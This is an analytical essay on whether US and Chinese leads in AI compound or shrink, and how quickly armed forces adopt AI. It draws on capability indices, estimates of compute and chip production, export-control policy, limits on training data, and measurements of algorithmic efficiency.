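# Rates of AI progress and the speed of military adoption: do gaps between nations widen?

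## The question and the measures used to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves fast enough that a year-old system is usually well behind the best. Armed forces change more slowly. They buy equipment on long cycles, train people to use it and rewrite procedures around it, which took years or decades with many earlier technologies. The United States and China both expect AI to matter for future military power, and much policy, such as that on chip exports, rests on assumptions about how the speed of AI progress interacts with the speed of military adoption.

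The question has two parts. The first is whether a country that leads in AI pulls further ahead simply because it leads. The second is whether a lead in AI turns into military strength. Either can happen without the other. A country's lead might grow every year without strengthening its army, or a small lead might matter a great deal because one army starts using its models much sooner than the other.

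### Two opposed expectations

On one view, a lead in AI compounds. Developers need compute (computing operations, or the chips that supply them) both to train AI and to run it. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods, which get more out of each chip. If AI models do part of this research, a better model also speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the limiting case, in which AI systems fully build their own successors. Anthropic expects that a government controlling a model with a new ability in targeting or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". The company is campaigning for tighter export controls and sells the models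 whose lead it wants to protect, so *2028* is more useful as a statement of the view than as evidence for it. *2028* also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by integrating AI faster into its economy and security services.

The opposite view is that leads shrink because knowledge spreads from country to country, a process usually called diffusion. A late starter already knows what works and can skip the leader's dead ends. It can take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied this reasoning to armed forces. Much of the research happens in private companies, and tagging holiday photos is similar to tagging objects in drone video, so military uses might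 spread quickly and leave early movers with little advantage. Horowitz also noted that this could fail, because rivals would find it harder to copy applications that came out of purely military research, and the cost of computing might price out all but the richest countries. The article dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, and its argument about costs applies more strongly to today's general models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues give a different reason to expect convergence. They argue that a developer whose spending keeps growing pulls away from one on a fixed budget at first, but the gap in prediction error later closes because extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements.

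### Compute, efficiency and the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two factors that affect how good a model a developer can train with a given amount of money. The first is hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how good a model those operations produce. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency rises and a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability.

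Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with twice as many chips as its rival, and methods that need a third of the operations, has six times the effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this definition, scaling up raw training compute by an "algorithmic multiplier". Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from money instead of compute, so their version also counts gains in hardware, and a developer's effective compute grows every year even on a flat budget. Both versions implicitly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make this assumption because they lacked the data to test it.

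A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Regulators often identify these models by the amount of compute used to train them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why that no longer works well. When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, the initial stage of training, on large amounts of data, used 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now get much of their improvement from distillation, machine-generated data and later training in reasoning, and official counts often leave out the compute these use. Identifying frontier models therefore requires testing them.

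### How a capability index works

A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is a poor measure of AI progress because it separates models only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. A new benchmark may be too hard for every model, and within a year or two the best models may all get nearly full marks. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks of differing difficulty into one score per model.

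The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses the simplest version in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a test of a Chinese model. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

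The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose a follower's model has ability 1 and the leader's has ability 2, and both attempt three tasks:

| Task difficulty δ | Follower's chance (θ = 1) | Leader's chance (θ = 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 1 (middling) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
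| 3 (hard) | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

The gap in ability is the same in every row, but someone who looked only at the easy task would conclude that the two models were nearly equal. In every row, the leader's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e, or about 2.7, times the follower's. CAISI sets its scale so that a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task, which makes the gap in this example about 182 points.

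The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of which models solved which tasks, by finding the values of θ and δ that fit it best. This doesn't require results for every model on every test, as long as the models have enough tests in common. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and plots the scores of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates. It measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the two trend lines.

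The research group Epoch AI maintains the other index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks and uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on single tasks. Using overall scores requires one more term, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every benchmark a slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope.

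The numbers 140 and 150 have no meaning by themselves, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving two models arbitrary scores: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. This makes ratios of scores meaningless, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, but differences between scores can still be compared with one another.

Both indices also reduce a range of abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of Epoch AI's index, found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall ability predicted. They also think their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, whereas an army might care more about images from a drone. Another problem is statistical. Item response theory was developed for exams with many students and comparatively few questions, but AI testing has few models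 and a great many questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the estimation methods able to cope with large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when the set of models is small or their abilities are not normally distributed. Comparisons between countries are vulnerable to this because each country has only a handful of models near the frontier.

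### Three measures of a gap

The gap between two countries can be expressed in several ways. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, set out three while comparing wages and regional development. The absolute difference is the leader's level minus the follower's, the ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's, and the time distance is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. Analysts often quote more than one for the same gap. For example, Epoch AI puts open-weight models an average of four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones.

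For a quantity that grows at a steady exponential rate, a simple formula links two of the measures: the time distance equals the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate. Assume that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold every year in both countries and that the follower is always seven months behind. Its efficiency today is what the leader's was seven months ago, and in seven months the leader's has grown by a factor of 6^(7/12), or about 2.8. If the leader starts at 100, the gap develops like this:

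| | Leader | Follower | Absolute difference | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 35 | 65 | 2.8 | 7 months |
| After 1 year | 600 | 211 | 389 | 2.8 | 7 months |
| After 2 years | 3,600 | 1,266 | 2,334 | 2.8 | 7 months |

Every year, the follower needs about 2.8 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model. The gap widens in absolute terms, growing sixfold annually, but the ratio and the time lag stay the same, so the two countries' relative positions don't change. If an index's scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assume, a constant ratio in effective compute appears as a constant gap in index points.

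The ratio and the time move together only while the pace of progress holds steady. If progress speeds up to twelvefold a year and the follower stays seven months behind, the ratio settles at about 4.3. If the ratio instead stays at 2.8, the lag falls to about five months. Faster AI progress can therefore make a gap look bigger or smaller, depending on which quantity one assumes is fixed. Many disagreements about whether rapid progress favours the leader stem from different choices of that assumption.

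This happens with real data too. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, compared the number of internet host computers per head in Finland and Slovenia. In 1996 Finland had 8.8 times as many and was just under three years ahead. By August 1999 the ratio had fallen to 8.0, but the lag had grown to nearly five years because growth in Slovenia had slowed sharply.

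A lag can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which is a matter of record. The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on the follower's future rate of progress. A country that was seven months behind last year may need two years to reach the level the leader had then if it loses access to chips.

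The right measure depends on what the capability is for. If the first model able to break into a certain kind of network gives its owner an advantage until the other side has one too, the right measure is time. If two sides run large numbers of models against each other, the ratio of their effective compute may matter more. Fogelson and colleagues note that no model can score above 100% on a test, so the follower eventually catches up on any fixed test, whatever happens to the underlying abilities.

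### From models to armed forces

Military comparisons need three lags. Model lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its routine use across an armed force. We specify routine use because an army can own a few AI systems for years before most of its units rely on them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) makes a similar distinction between the date a technology arrives in a country and how intensively people there go on to use it.

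There is reason to expect adoption lags with AI in particular. Horowitz compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which economists class as general-purpose technologies: they keep improving, have uses in most sectors and deliver their full benefits only after people change how they work to suit them. A military that invents one use may still fail to exploit it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first imagined it as a base for planes that would spot for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Horowitz uses the term "adoption capacity" for the money and organisational ability a military needs to make such a change.

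Fielded lag combines the other two measures. It is the difference in age between the AI that two armed forces actually use, and the country with the better models can be the one behind. If a country's laboratories are seven months ahead of its rival's but its forces take a year longer to adopt new models, its soldiers will be using AI that is five months behind the rival's.

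## Growth in computing power and data, and how countries share them

Computing power is a useful place to check whether leads in AI compound, because outsiders can count chips and data centres more easily than they can observe research. A growing ratio between two countries' computing power might be evidence of compounding, depending on what caused it. Fast growth alone is not evidence, since computing power could grow at the same rate in both.

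### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the largest training runs now take roughly 10,000 times as many operations as they did then. Developers seldom publish these figures, so Epoch AI usually estimates them from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and the amount of data. An estimate for one model can easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that matters little over a 10,000-fold rise unless the recent estimates all err in the same direction.

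Developers achieve this growth by spending more and by getting more for each dollar. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply a 5.2-fold yearly increase in compute, close to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in total compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

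To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. On this measure, the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. Growth in total installed compute also seems to have slowed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that it was growing 3.3-fold a year, but in November Epoch AI estimated 2.6-fold growth over the past year. The slowdown may be smaller than these figures suggest, because peak speed doesn't account for memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. When Epoch AI included these, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

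Growth in training compute may slow. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. To keep up fivefold growth, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year, so a run that started with 2% of them would need 64% five years later. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories have so far expanded faster than the world's total compute, which can't continue indefinitely. Speeding up chip production would be hard when capital spending on AI already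 approaches $1 trillion a year.

A slowdown doesn't favour either country in itself, though it would lengthen the time lag that goes with any given ratio.

### How much each country has

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites estimates from Epoch AI of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* breaks China's total down by how its companies obtained the chips:

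| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Chinese manufacturers supplied less than a third of the 2.8 million. ChinaTalk also reached about 2.8 million in a separate estimate based on the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude. After news of a single smuggling plot, it raised its estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

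The difference in chip production is much larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the edges of the confidence intervals. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei makes 1 to 2% as much as total US production. Huawei's disadvantage is smaller per dollar. Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip, but the two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running a model than for training one.

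Chips help to train a large model only if a developer can connect enough of them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, then estimated the power available for computing from how much heat the units could remove. They left out one zone because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. At other buildings, blurred colours around the cooling fans suggested that the fans were turning and the site was in use. They used sales records to infer which chips Huawei would have had available four months before each building opened.

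The Huawei Horinger campus has an estimated computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%. The gap between the largest sites will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the campus in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

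China's advantage is in energy. It has produced more than the United States since 2010, as TIME notes, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable, and Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for every H100-equivalent. But China is short of chips, so its energy advantage won't help much until it can make or buy more of them.

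It is hard to tell from these figures whether the ratio between the two countries has risen or fallen. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, but other American owners may have lost some of the share these five gained. China's share appears steady when Tao's 15% is compared with ChinaTalk's 14%, but ChinaTalk's figure includes rented chips and would be 9% without them. If the earlier estimate covered only chips that Chinese companies owned, their share has dropped substantially.

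Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes but falling behind in the speed of each chip. Nvidia sold 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 imply a ratio of 3.9. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed per chip to grow from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027. The main cause is that US policy restricts Huawei's access to the best manufacturing equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Because much of the widening is deliberate, this widening gap is weak evidence that a lead in AI compounds by itself.

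### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia at first responded by designing chips just within the limits. Its H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. After officials banned the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but enough memory bandwidth to be very good at running models. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Policy then loosened for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, began to consider H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

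A Chinese company could also rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

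Rented chips were the largest part of China's compute in ChinaTalk's count, and may have been the fastest-growing. Shortly before the rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported a forecast that Chinese companies' remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November 2026, *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could result in a lag of up to nine months, up from an average of about seven since 2023. Both outcomes depend on enforcement. The rule applies when an exporter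 knows how a data centre will use the chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia under the earlier restrictions.

The consultancy Rhodium Group modelled two policies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms:

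| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China rents compute from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the strict scenario, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that doubling adds about nine months to China's lag in total compute. Its lag in models may grow by less, since efficiency gains and distillation also affect it.

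Supporters of controls argue that they take effect slowly. A ban stops new purchases but leaves existing chips running. If a country with a sixth of its rival's compute lost all new supply while the rival's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rival's lead would grow from 6-fold to about 16-fold after one year and 41-fold after two. Stockpiles add to the delay. Huawei hoarded foreign memory and unfinished chips in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use up what remains in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. It also warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

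Critics, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that controls push China to replace American chips sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips beginning to be used to run popular models and for some training. DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Each chip is worth roughly half an H100, so together they would about match Horinger's present capacity. It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. The Institute for Progress argues that selling chips to China would do little to slow its move to domestic ones, and Chan (2026), in testimony to Congress, described an aggressive Chinese campaign for self-sufficiency in nearly every part of the industry. Chinese developers still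 have reason to prefer American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented.

Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the critics' argument. If the critics are entirely right, strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a looser policy keeps it slow. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, but the strict policy produces a much larger gap before then. If controls speed up Chinese production by less than this, the strict policy also leaves a larger gap in 2030. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 2030, when a self-sufficient China would no longer be vulnerable to controls.

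### Training data

Developers also need data, which spreads between countries differently from chips. Language models initially learn mostly from public text, which both countries can collect. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply somewhat by reusing text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a text up to four times works almost as well as using new text. A shared limit tends to narrow the gap between countries, because the leader reaches it first.

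Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is a way around the limit on training data. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Generating and checking it takes compute, so a country with more chips can make more of it and turn a lead in compute into a lead in data. The follower can also benefit from the leader's data, though. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The committee was arguing for tougher policy, and "much" is imprecise, but any model that the public can use can be distilled to some extent, meaning that its outputs can be used to train another model.

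A common argument for compounding concerns users. A better model attracts more of them, their conversations and corrections provide data, and the data makes the next model better still. This requires extra data to keep paying off, and the returns diminish. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the prediction error of language models with

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

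where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens of training data, and E, A and B are constants. Doubling the data cuts the last term, the error due to limited data, by only about 18%. With their constants, a leader with 10 trillion tokens has a data error of 0.09 and a follower with 1 trillion has 0.18. If both then collect ten times as much, the errors are 0.05 and 0.09. The leader still has ten times the data, but the gap in error has roughly halved.

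The formula describes ordinary text, but a user's correction of a failed programming task may be worth far more than a web page of the same length. However, evidence from other industries also points to diminishing returns. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history got longer, but by less and less, while adding more products to a category made almost no difference.

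More users don't always give a developer more training data. American developers typically do not train on business customers' data by default, and people who run a downloaded open-weight model privately send nothing back to its developer. The House committee found that Americans in many industries already rely on open-weight models from China, but Chinese developers get no conversations to learn from when these users run the models privately. User data probably helps the leading companies somewhat, but there is little sign that it steadily widens the gap between countries.

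The argument is stronger for data that only a government holds. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies that received more data, because they worked for police forces with many surveillance cameras, later produced more new commercial software than those that received less. Armed forces have sonar recordings, radar returns and drone footage that a rival cannot download from the web or extract by questioning a chatbot, so a lead in this data should last longer than a lead in public text.

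Battlefield data goes to the forces that operate the sensors and fight, such as Ukraine's drone units, and not necessarily to the country with the best AI models. This data can go out of date quickly when an enemy changes its camouflage or jamming, and it is useful only if the force records, labels and shares it. A military that has been slow to adopt AI will have collected less of it, so a lead in adoption can itself grow over time.

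## Growth in algorithmic efficiency and who gains from it

A better training method is information, so it can spread between countries more easily than chips can. But some methods help only developers with huge budgets, and companies keep others secret.

### How analysts estimate the gain

The direct way to measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency is to train one model with an old method and another with a new one, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Developers can make a similar comparison between their own successive models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It knows how performance rises with compute under its 2025 methods, so it can calculate that those methods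 would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient.

Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's methods to measure its gains in algorithmic efficiency. They can experiment with public methods, but usually only on a small scale, and many of these experiments measure only how well a model predicts text after initial training, so they miss improvements from later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The company presents this as an example of what models can gain from reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and are rewarded for success. Prediction error can also improve without a matching gain in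 abilities. The independent evaluator METR estimates that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured improvement in the models' abilities hasn't sped up to match.

The other approach is statistical. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with estimates of each model's training compute, using

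C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving that rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as many operations. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold every year.

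The annual gain is very uncertain, ranging from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Two Llama generations imply annual gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, and another implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy and had only four models from each generation.

The estimate also depends on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those are too high for recent models, as they may well be, the formula counts improvements from better methods as improvements from compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's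 Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. As a reply to the post points out, "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This evidence is first-hand but comes from a single company. The estimates by Ho and colleagues imply a more even split. With compute held constant, better methods would have raised scores on their scale by about 0.3 a year, compared with a total rise of 0.55 a year.

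Earlier estimates were lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a gain of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The highest recent figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. On this measure, the compute needed to match a level somebody else had already reached, as a follower has to do, fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This may overstate progress in methods, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. Some models also benefit from distillation, which their own compute figures leave out.

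### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

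This doesn't conflict with the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues, because prices can fall for reasons unrelated to training efficiency. One reason is cheaper hardware. Without the yearly 49% rise in chip performance per dollar, the fall in price would be nearly ninefold. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, even though this uses more training compute for a given capability. Competition between sellers lowers prices too. Reasoning models, by contrast, get better results by working through a problem at length before answering, which makes each answer more expensive.

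*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a given level of performance were falling five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, the study used only open-weight models, which reduced the effect of changing profit margins, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. The remaining gain was about threefold a year.

For an army that wants to use AI rather than train it, price matters more. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, so a buyer who waits three months pays about a third as much. After two years, the decline slows to 32% a quarter. An army that adopts a capability a year after launch can therefore buy more than ten times as much of it as its rival could have bought for the same money at launch, though by then the rival can buy at the lower price too. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold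 a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games, and none of the five benchmarks tested military work.

### Gains that depend on scale

The sixfold estimate from 2024 assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often wrong. They started with a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and removed improvements to see how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half. Even including the switch to the transformer, the improvements they tested made small models less than 10 times as efficient, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

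Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain comes from methods that work better at larger scale. They trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets raised the advantage of even an early transformer to 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data, which also matters more in large runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer that had kept its training runs at 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms in a decade, less than from better hardware.

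Their result depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters. The total also depends heavily on how LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied. They didn't test improvements in data or reinforcement learning, and their analysis ends in 2023.

Other evidence suggests that scale also matters for newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, with a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for large runs and find that it grows with compute. Nobody has cleanly measured whether reinforcement learning depends on scale too, but Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a reward can reinforce the success.

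Small developers have still gained a good deal from public work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, which a single H100 can supply in under a day, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The tests were fairly easy and the results were noisy. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, some gains favour developers with less compute.

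How much scale dependence matters between two countries depends on how far apart their compute budgets are. Forethought quotes figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, in which the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold at 10^15 operations to 28-fold at 10^17. At that pace, a developer with six times its rival's compute gets about 1.8 times as much benefit from the switch, so its sixfold lead produces a performance gap that would have required an 11-fold lead with LSTMs. This helps the leader, but the transformer is an extreme case, and both sides get most of the benefit. Davidson's hypothetical example gives a milder result. If the company had used its 2026 methods with only its 2025 compute, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones instead of 3.3 times. Scale dependence is therefore a serious problem for a university or a small company, but much less so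 for a country with a sixth of its rival's chips.

Scale also affects who finds new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who concluded that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That gives the leader a head start. However, Forethought points out that such methods become easier to notice as budgets grow. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. A follower that reaches the compute level at which the leader made a discovery has a good chance of making it independently.

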